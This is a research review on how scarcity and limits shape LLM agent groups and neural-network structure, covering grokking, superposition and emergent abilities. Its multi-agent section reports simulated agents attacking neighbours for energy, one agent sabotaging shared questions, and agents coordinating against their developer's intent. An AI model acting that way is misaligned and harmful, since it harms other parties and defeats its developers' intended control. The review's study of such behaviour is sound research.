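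A cleaner experiment with current models comes from Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to submit to one of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as down. In the main test nine agents remained, with one decision left. All nine saw a record of a successful request to A, which could now process six jobs, while server B could process two. If $m$ agents request A and $b$ request B, the number of jobs completed is

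$$\min(m, 6) + \min(b, 2)$$

If seven of nine agents send their requests to A and two send theirs to B, A completes six jobs and B completes two, for a total of eight. If all nine choose A, it still completes only six, and B is idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have a two-in-three chance of getting a place there, but would be certain of one at B.

Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed 6.00 to 6.04 jobs on average. These were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Nine agents who each chose A independently with a probability of 0.74 would complete 7.40 jobs on average.

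The agents had received identical prompts, which gave them the same odds of choosing A. They couldn't have been copying one another, because they couldn't see one another's choices. Ezaki and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one, with the same set of numbers used overall. GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different numbers. Gemini went from 5.50 to 7.25. The share of requests going to A hardly changed (160 of 216 for Sol with common numbers, 158 with different ones), so the gain came from which agents chose alike. Claude Haiku sent every request to A whatever the numbers were.

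This is close to the crowded regime of the minority game, where too many agents react to one signal in the same way. Like Cavagna's made-up history, the common number contains nothing useful about the resource but can align the choices of everyone who receives it. Firms competing for chips differ in far more ways than these agents do, so the result does not carry over to them directly. A plan to keep agents apart also does not guarantee that they will act independently. In July 2026, a group of AI agents acted together even though their developer meant them to work separately.

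### When agents can run out

In those experiments, an agent that doesn't get the scarce resource loses a point or misses a deadline. In two other studies, agents can run out of what they need to keep operating. The older one, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), draws on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents with fixed rules gather food on a grid. It replaces the fixed rules with language models. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 from a food source. If it has no energy left, it dies. Agents can also reproduce, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

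With food available and the population capped at 60, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce and shared little. To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 16.7 per cent. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only about six trials of each kind.

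These figures show large differences between models, but they don't show that scarcity caused the attacks. Testing that would require putting the same two agents on a grid with food, and the trials with plentiful food used a much larger population that could also reproduce. Agents also had little to gain from attacking, since the grid had no food. Killing a neighbour yields at most about 20 units, enough to stand still for about 20 more rounds. But the standard instructions stated that the grid had food sources, so an agent may have attacked to gain time to look for food that didn't exist.

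Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself the thing that uses up energy. Five agents lived through 30 rounds, and every token they generated had a cost. For a model with $S$ billion parameters that generates $T$ tokens, the cost was

$$0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

so a model with 9 billion parameters paid one and a half times as much per token as one with 4 billion. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. Several agents who answered the same question correctly had to split the reward. An agent that reached zero stopped until another agent donated energy to it.

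When each agent was instructed to maximise its own energy, none of them donated any. The three small models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, one small agent used 29 per cent of its actions to donate energy. Nearly all donations went to reviving the two larger models, which were the least efficient in the group and now lasted 19.2 and 10.4 rounds. But donating depleted the donors' energy, two of the small agents ran out in some runs, and no agent earned as much energy as it spent.

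Hansen and colleagues then halved the number of questions from 12 a round to 6 and expected the agents to struggle. Under the individual goal, the small models again survived every round. One of the larger models lasted 9.2 rounds instead of 14.0, and the other lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2. There were only five runs of each kind and they varied widely, so neither change means much. Agents picked the same question as each other more often, 17.2 times a run instead of 12.8, as expected with fewer to choose from.

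In a separate version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times in all. Sabotage was rarer than GPT-4o's attacks in the Sugarscape study, but the incentives were different. An attack gained the agent energy, whereas sabotage gained it none and used up its turn.

### A budget of words

Scarcity can also apply to the words agents use to describe what they see. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) reports on language-model agents that drew a shared picture, each controlling a square of 20 by 20 pixels. Their only goal was to do something together. Without limits, 25 agents produced elaborate separate drawings that formed no common image. Auber then gave each agent a word budget. If an agent could describe the emerging picture within the budget, it could act on that description. Otherwise, it had to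 copy a neighbour's pixels. In a session with nine agents, the drawings became simpler and began to merge.

Auber treats such a limit as necessary for language-model agents to produce anything collective. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the instruction to copy would make neighbouring squares look alike whether or not words were scarce. The sessions also differed in the number of agents. Two controls would help: agents with no budget that copy just as often, and agents over budget that don't change their squares.

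A later version of the same project suggests that scarcity isn't necessary. It dropped the word budget and had a separate agent score how easy the whole picture was to describe relative to how complex it was to produce. Guided by that score, the drawing agents completed one another's shapes and produced a recognisable cat drinking milk, so the shared measure of success had at least as much effect as the shortage of words.

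### Adapting to scarcity or repeating a story

Human writing contains many stories about scarcity, so a language model placed in a shortage might continue the kind of story its instructions resemble instead of responding to the shortage itself. If the model is adapting to the shortage, its behaviour should change when the amounts or results change, even if the wording stays the same, whereas if it is repeating a story, its behaviour should change with the wording, even if the amounts stay the same.

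When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to their two-agent trial, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. They suggest that the original aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it weakened once the danger was only a game. But the amounts of energy had not changed, so the result fits the story explanation at least as well. The result is also fragile, because if there were six trials of each kind, a gap this wide would turn up by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both wordings.

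The same study found similar behaviour with milder words for killing. However, the rest of the prompt still told agents that they could die, listed their descendants, and asked for their "thoughts and feelings", so agents still had strong cues for a survival story.

In the El Farol runs, the experimenters also gave the agents a character in their prompts. Groups of three agents with one place between them overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds when described as cautious and in 89 per cent when described as optimistic. Technical wording can matter as much. After Ezaki and colleagues told agents that server A might recover, Claude Haiku tried it in 1.4 per cent of decisions with a compact status report and in 99.3 per cent with a longer one, although both reports gave the same out-of-date capacities.

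Changing the server's capacity or the number of jobs had mixed effects. When server A could process three jobs instead of six, Claude Haiku still sent every request there, and GPT-6 Luna sent 90.7 per cent. When only six jobs remained instead of nine, both models completed everything they could. Haiku had not changed its behaviour, but A now had room for all of them. Scarcity can therefore make a group perform much worse without changing what any of its members do, and a researcher who records only the outcome could mistake the worse result for a change in behaviour.

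The Energy Society gives better evidence of adaptation. Under the group goal, donations stopped when Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, because every agent then stayed active and none needed reviving. The instruction to help the group was therefore not enough by itself to produce donations. Under the individual goal, hard questions made up 38.1 per cent of attempts when agents could see past results and 56.6 per cent when they couldn't, which suggests that agents with access to the results used their failures to choose easier questions. A stricter test would show agents false results and check whether their choices changed to match.

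Training is a third influence, and it can outweigh both the shortage and the instructions. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations of 100 agents in a version of Sugarscape where agents need two foods and must trade to get enough of both. Both populations had the same resources and the same prompt telling them to be selfish. One used the ordinary Qwen3-14B model, and the other used a copy trained on cooperative arguments from a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. The trained agents completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the ordinary ones. Old age caused 85 per cent of deaths among the trained agents and starvation caused the rest, while only 13 per cent of the ordinary agents lived to old age. A claim that scarcity makes AI agents violent or generous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model and its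 training.

A few hundred trials per model of the two-agent Sugarscape experiment would be enough to separate these influences. Some trials would have food and others none, and both kinds would be run with violent words such as "die" and "kill" and with neutral terms such as "stop" and "transfer". In half the trials, an attack would yield no energy, and the agents would be told this in their instructions. An agent that attacked only when the wording was violent, regardless of food or energy, would be following the story, while one that attacked only when food was short and an attack yielded energy would be responding to its situation.

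## How limits inside a neural network produce new structure

Limits are easier to study in a single neural network than in a group of agents, because an experimenter can train the network twice from the same random starting values, once with a limit and once without. Any lasting difference in structure must then come from the limit. Researchers have limited the size of a network's parameters, its width, the length of its connections, and how much one learner can pass on to the next. The evidence of causation is much stronger for some of these limits than for others.

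### A penalty on large weights

In 2021 Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles and found an effect they called *grokking*. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. With a modulus of 113, they return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums. The experimenter trains the network on some of them and keeps the rest as a test. Training mainly adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that multiply the signals passing from one unit to the next. The network soon gets every training sum right and most test sums wrong. For a long time nothing seems to change, and then accuracy on the test sums climbs to nearly 100 per cent.

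These experiments usually include *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root of that sum, $\lVert\theta\rVert$, is the *weight norm*.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to two *circuits*, internal mechanisms that turn an input into an answer. One memorises the training sums, while the other calculates the answer and so also works on new sums. Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network calculates by representing each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles, which wrap round automatically.

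One circuit is more *efficient* than another if it gives the right answer an equally high score with a smaller weight norm. Suppose, for illustration, that the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 and the calculating circuit a norm of 6. Their penalties are $50\alpha$ and $18\alpha$. Both circuits get the training sums right, so the task loss barely distinguishes them, but training can lower the total loss by strengthening the calculating circuit and weakening the memorising one. The memorising circuit develops first only because the network learns it faster.

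To test whether these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two lookup tables whose contents were fixed but whose strengths could change during training. The simulation grokked, but when they made the generalising table less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

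The account also predicts a *critical dataset size*. Every extra training sum makes memorising more expensive, while a circuit that calculates needs no change. With very few sums, memorising should therefore be cheaper, and above some number calculating should be. Varma and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They trained networks on random answers, which leave nothing to do except memorise. The weight norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples. In networks that calculated, it stayed flat.
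- They took networks that had mastered all the sums and went on training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to almost zero. The drop came at the same size whatever the strength of the penalty, as the theory had predicted.
- They trained 200 networks on datasets near the critical size, where the circuits should be evenly matched. At least six settled at a middling accuracy, 83 per cent in one example.

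The middle test, "ungrokking", is the most convincing. The networks lost an ability they already had, although they were given no new or conflicting examples, and the theory had predicted roughly where this would happen. The evidence from partial grokking is weaker, since it rests on six runs out of 200 and the theory allowed for partial grokking but did not require it.

None of these tests removes the penalty altogether. Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it requires the penalty, since other researchers had already seen grokking without it, though more slowly and less often. They suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, has a similar bias.

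### Grokking without the penalty

Work since 2025 has shown that the penalty is not necessary, and has partly explained why it seemed to be. Once a network gets every training sum right, it can reduce its loss further by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this eventually causes rounding errors. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, adds up exponentials of the scores. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's score is roughly 16 or 17 points ahead of the others, the computer therefore rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0. Learning then stops, sometimes before the network has made any progress on the test sums.

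Prieto and colleagues showed that weight decay had, in effect, been preventing a rounding error. When they replaced softmax with a formula that grows linearly for positive scores, networks that had been stuck at chance with 40 per cent of the sums grokked without any penalty, while their weight norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scaled up the scores, and the networks generalised without a long delay.

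A limit on the input can have a similar effect. The usual encoding gives each number its own slot in a list of 113, which makes memorising easy. When Prieto and colleagues used random binary codes of length 14 instead, memorising became harder and the networks generalised from the start, again without a penalty.

The penalty doesn't have to be on the ordinary weight norm. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, produced grokking with penalties that push many weights to zero or lower the rank of weight matrices. The delay was inversely proportional to the product of the penalty's strength and the learning rate. The ordinary norm often rose as the networks generalised, so generalisation doesn't require the norm to fall. A penalty helps if the general solution has the property that the penalty favours.

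*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) described the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation, or grokking, as still unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested the link directly in a preprint, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). After every training step, they rescaled the weights to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which the network normally grokked. The networks grokked at every norm within the main range tested, but a norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubled the time it took. Rescaling the weights only once, then letting the norm change freely, made little difference. The effect changed when they added layer normalisation, a standard component of large language models that makes the overall scale of the weights matter less.

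The same penalty can also be too strong. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough to solve. Every example has one faint feature that always gives the right label, along with many noise features that don't predict it at all. The reliable feature's final share of the output is

$$\theta_* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

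where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the reliable feature, and $q$ is roughly the fraction of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, $q$ is about 0.1. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With no penalty, $\theta_*$ is 1: the model learns the reliable feature completely, but late, because the feature is faint. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it is 0, and the model never learns the feature. There is a catch in the unpenalised case, which is that the noise features must not outnumber the examples. If they do, they can fit every label by themselves, $q$ is 0, and the model stays at chance.

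Experiments on real networks show the same rise and fall. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks of about 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10. With no penalty, they grokked in 20 per cent of runs. This rose to 27 per cent at a penalty strength of 0.01 and 90 per cent at 0.1, then fell to zero at 1.0. The best strength depends heavily on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, needed a penalty 5,000 times stronger than a simpler network did, mostly because the two used different training algorithms.

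So weight decay causes networks to generalise sooner and more reliably on these small tasks, within a range of strengths. It may also help them keep generalising. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks trained without weight decay learned to generalise and then, after around ten million steps, lost the ability on the same data. Varma's theory doesn't cover this collapse because it assumes a weight penalty.

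The critical dataset size also depends on where the network gets its information. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) gave a network only 20 per cent of the sums modulo 107, too few for it to grok even after 30,000 iterations. It succeeded when it also learned to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked sums modulo 113. This result is consistent with a threshold, because the imitated outputs gave the network information about addition beyond what its 20 per cent of the sums contained.

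Grokking may not always build new structure. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers followed identical reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. In these models, grokking only connected memorised facts to circuits that already existed. The study also reports cases in which test scores rose late without the expected circuit forming.

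### Room to memorise

Adding parameters also makes memorising easier. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. Small models that could learn the task generalised at once, while larger models memorised first and generalised later.

A lack of room to memorise does not explain why small models generalise without a delay. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The answers to half of the division problems modulo 113, treated as random, contain about 43,000 bits, so a model should need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Models well above this estimated size still generalised without a delay.

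What seems to matter is speed. Song and Ye measured how long models took to memorise random answers and fitted the formula

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

where $f$ is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's capacity and time is in passes through the data. A model with twice the capacity it needs takes about 3,100 passes. One with ten times the capacity takes about 37, which leaves much less time to find the general method first. The model size at which memorising became faster than generalising tracked the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

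Song and Ye changed the size of the models themselves, so their experiment does show that size affects the delay. The explanation in terms of competing speeds rests on a correlation between two curves. Tight capacity also didn't create an ability that the larger models lacked, since many of those reached the same accuracy later. (How model size affects abilities in large language models is a different problem, because few of them train on one small dataset thousands of times.)

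### More features than dimensions

A network's *width*, $m$, is the number of values it uses to represent something at one stage of processing. We can think of these values as coordinates in an $m$-dimensional space, and a *feature*, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. At most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, a network stores more than $m$ features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

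Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The network stores the features that are present by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the sum points along that feature's arrow and replacing any negative number with 0. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are $\cos 120° = -0.5$, which become 0, so recovery is perfect. If two features are present, each of those two has a reading of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

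The alternative is to give two of the features a dimension each and drop the third.

| Features present | Squared error, three overlapping arrows | Squared error, third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 if it is the third, otherwise 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 1 if they include the third, otherwise 0 |
| Three | 3 | 1 |

If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the average error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$ with overlap and $p$ without it. For features present a tenth of the time, the error is 0.0165 with overlap and 0.1 without. Overlap increases the error once $p$ exceeds about 0.46. Superposition is therefore a good response to limited width only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

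In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and recover artificial features, and found that the directions representing these features formed regular shapes, including pentagons (five features in two dimensions) and tetrahedra (four in three). They warned that this geometry might be partly specific to their model.

Widening the network to three dimensions removes the reason for the overlap, because the three arrows can then be at right angles and every reading is exact. Individual neurons may still respond to several features, however. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the fraction of neurons responding to just one feature peaked when there was one neuron per feature, and was lower when there were neurons to spare. A different starting value also produced many more single-feature neurons without increasing the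 loss, even with fewer neurons than features. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the network is short of space.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy model to connect limited width with scaling laws. They found that weight decay controls how much superposition occurs. With strong weight decay, the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest. Its loss then depends on how common the ignored features are, and follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

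With a weak penalty, or one that pushes the feature directions towards length 1, the network represents nearly all the features, and most of the loss comes from interference between them. For $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

For the three arrows, $\kappa = \sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, which is exactly their overlap. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, $\kappa^2$ is close to $1/m$. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so doubling the width $m$ should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues found this pattern for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

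For the toy model, this is good evidence that limited width causes the overlapping structure, because the experimenters changed the width and the penalty themselves. The experiments also show that limited width alone doesn't determine how the network represents features. Depending on the penalty, the same narrow network either shares its dimensions among all the features or drops most of them. The penalty that helps a network grok also discourages superposition.

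The evidence from real language models is only correlational. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$, so doubling the width would cut it by about 47 per cent instead of the predicted 50. But the wider models in these families also tended to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss comes from limited depth, so we can't determine from the exponent how much of the improvement was due to width.

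Later work has extended the theory without closing that gap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalises it, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the losses of one model family, Pythia, are consistent with inverse-width scaling, though its evidence is weaker for width and depth than for training time. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), concludes that the match supports one interpretation of a model's output layer but does not identify what drives loss in the rest of the network. To test the theory, researchers should train a set of language models that differ only in width, or only in how common different features are in their training text, and predict the loss beforehand.

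### A price on long connections

In a brain, a long connection takes up space and energy, whereas in an ordinary artificial network the units have no location and every connection costs the same. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) gave them locations. They placed the units of a recurrent network, one whose units feed signals back to one another over time, at fixed points in a three-dimensional grid. The networks had to remember a goal and then choose a step towards it. Training added a penalty to the task loss, which in simplified form was

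$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $c_{ij}$ measures how easily signals pass between them along all routes, direct and indirect. At the same weight and the same $c_{ij}$, a connection four times as long carries four times the penalty, so it remains only if it helps with the task enough to offset that penalty.

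The trained networks were modular, with dense connections within groups of units and few between them. They also had the "small-world" pattern found in brains, in which a few long connections link the groups. Units that carried related information tended to sit close together. Comparison networks with an ordinary penalty, which penalized a connection's weight regardless of its length, did about as well on the task but developed less of this structure.

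Later work has repeated the approach with other kinds of network. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) applied it to ordinary recurrent networks and to spiking ones, whose units communicate in brief pulses. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity kept rising as the distance penalty grew. Networks with a general penalty on connections instead of a distance penalty also became somewhat modular, but their modularity peaked at a weaker penalty and then declined. Some of the modularity therefore comes from having fewer connections of any length, and only the rest comes from penalizing distance.

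The penalty on long connections causes the structure, since the experimenters imposed it and the comparison networks lacked it. Short connections follow almost directly from the penalty, so they aren't much of a discovery. Modules are more interesting, because short connections could also have formed an even mesh with no groups. A stricter test would be to remove the penalty after the modules had formed, continue training, and see whether they dissolve.

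Modular wiring doesn't seem to be useful in itself. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) built modular or small-world recurrent connections by hand into networks with no penalty on wiring, and performance did not change. The pattern is a good way to reduce wiring, but that doesn't benefit a network whose wiring isn't penalized.

Limiting the number of connections, regardless of their length, has a clearer effect inside transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform each of several simple tasks. The limit had reorganised the network, making these parts about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers with a similar loss. Removing only the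 part used for a given task severely damaged performance on that task.

### Passing a language on

Limits on what one learner passes to the next can shape a whole language. In *iterated learning*, each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tried this with people and an invented language, which began as random names for 27 moving pictures. The pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. Each participant studied the names for about half of the pictures and then named all 27. Those names became the language for the next participant, through ten generations.

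This *learning bottleneck* makes random names hard to preserve, because nobody can guess a random name for a picture they haven't seen. A *compositional* language, in which parts of a word stand for parts of the meaning, needs only nine pieces, three each for shape, colour and motion. The names of a random half of the pictures will almost always include all nine.

An easier way to make a language learnable, however, is to use the same word for many things. This happened in the first experiment, where every picture that moved horizontally in one chain ended up with the name "tuge". In the second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed pictures from the training set if their name duplicated another's, and compositional languages appeared. One of them marked the kind of motion with the endings "-ki", "-plo" and "-pilu".

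Removing duplicates was an artificial substitute for the need to be understood. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced it with real communication between pairs of participants. Structure developed when new pairs learned the language in each generation and used it to communicate. When the same pair kept playing together, they could communicate well, but their names stayed largely unstructured because nobody new had to learn them. Structure therefore required both pressures, the need to communicate and the need for new people to learn the language. Because the researchers removed one pressure at a time, the experiment is among the best evidence in any of these cases that a limit causes new organisation.

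Neural networks give broadly similar results. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) compared languages that artificial agents developed with and without iterated learning. Without it, the link between sentences and meanings was entirely arbitrary by the study's measure. In *An iterated learning model of language change* (2024), the best bottleneck size grew in proportion to the number of dimensions in the space of meanings and signals, so here too the bottleneck can be the wrong size.

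*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) describes agents that had to tell each other about two hidden physical properties of objects on a ramp. Without iterated learning, the agents scored 93.6 per cent on combinations they had trained on and 77.7 per cent on new ones. With iterated learning, they lost some accuracy in training but developed more compositional messages. A method designed to make messages efficient did not produce the same structure. The bottleneck also stopped working when the agents could keep adjusting the part of the network that processed what they saw, because they then found ways around it and generalised less well.

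Kirby's bottleneck reduces the number of examples a learner sees. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) points out that most deep-learning versions instead reduce how much information the learner can extract from the examples. Success with one kind of bottleneck therefore doesn't automatically confirm results from the other.

Tests with large language models are fewer and less conclusive. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had language models learn invented languages and use them in a communication game. The languages acquired some structure, and passing them between generations made them easier to learn, but sometimes the vocabulary shrank to a few words with many meanings, as in Kirby's first experiment. Large language models have already learned from vast amounts of compositional human language, so even a clear success would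 be hard to attribute to the bottleneck. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) makes use of this earlier learning by feeding a model's answers back to it as the next set of examples, so that the sequence drifts towards the model's existing biases.

The same drift can be harmful when developers train models on other models' output. Rare events drop out of the data, so later models fail to learn them, a problem called *model collapse*. Repeated copying through a narrow channel favours whatever is easy to copy. Useful distinctions survive only if something else, such as a listener who has to understand the message, penalises their loss.

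## Why abilities can appear suddenly as models grow

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which scores rose sharply as models grew. On three-digit addition, for example, scores went from 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The researchers suggested that further growth might bring more such abilities.

One example is Word in Context, a test of how well a model understands word meanings. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the network's design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design but used several times as much training compute, and it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

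The threshold for a given task varied with the model and its training. GPT-3 began to add numbers at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about five times as many. In one study, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in small models of a different type. Wei and colleagues accepted that better data could make an ability appear in a smaller model.

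### Ten tokens that must all be right

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

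For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | All ten right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column shows that the first model already gets half of every answer right, but someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the first model can't do the task and the third can.

The same arithmetic removes most of the drama from the addition scores. If each answer had three digits and each digit were an independent token, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. That is a gain of 19 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and 13 points per doubling between the last two. There is no jump left to explain. (The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

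Small tests and untested gaps between model sizes can also make progress look more abrupt than it is. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Nobody had measured models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, for example, so gradual improvement across that range could look like a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance at arithmetic improved gradually with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. They also deliberately made an ability seem to appear suddenly in a family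 of image-compressing networks. The networks improved smoothly with size, but the results showed a jump when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cut-off.

This shows that the choice of metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that every jump comes from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. The all-or-nothing score is also still valid. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so the change from 0.1 to 90 per cent is real for anyone who needs the correct sum.

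Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, models gave steadily more probability to the right answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They added that this did not explain why the scores later rose or predict the scale at which they would.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden jumps in ability but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during a single training run. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

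Some evidence of this kind is weak. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report a sudden shift in its vocabulary that the loss curve did not reveal, and take this as evidence that such shifts are not just artefacts of scoring. But a string counts as a correct word only if all its characters are right, so some of their measures have the flaw that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

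### A critical loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for real thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that model size was the wrong thing to plot. Meta's LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with less than a tenth of the parameters, because it trained on more and better text. They therefore plotted scores against loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

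Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were large and briefly trained or small and trained on far more text. On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, a set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation.

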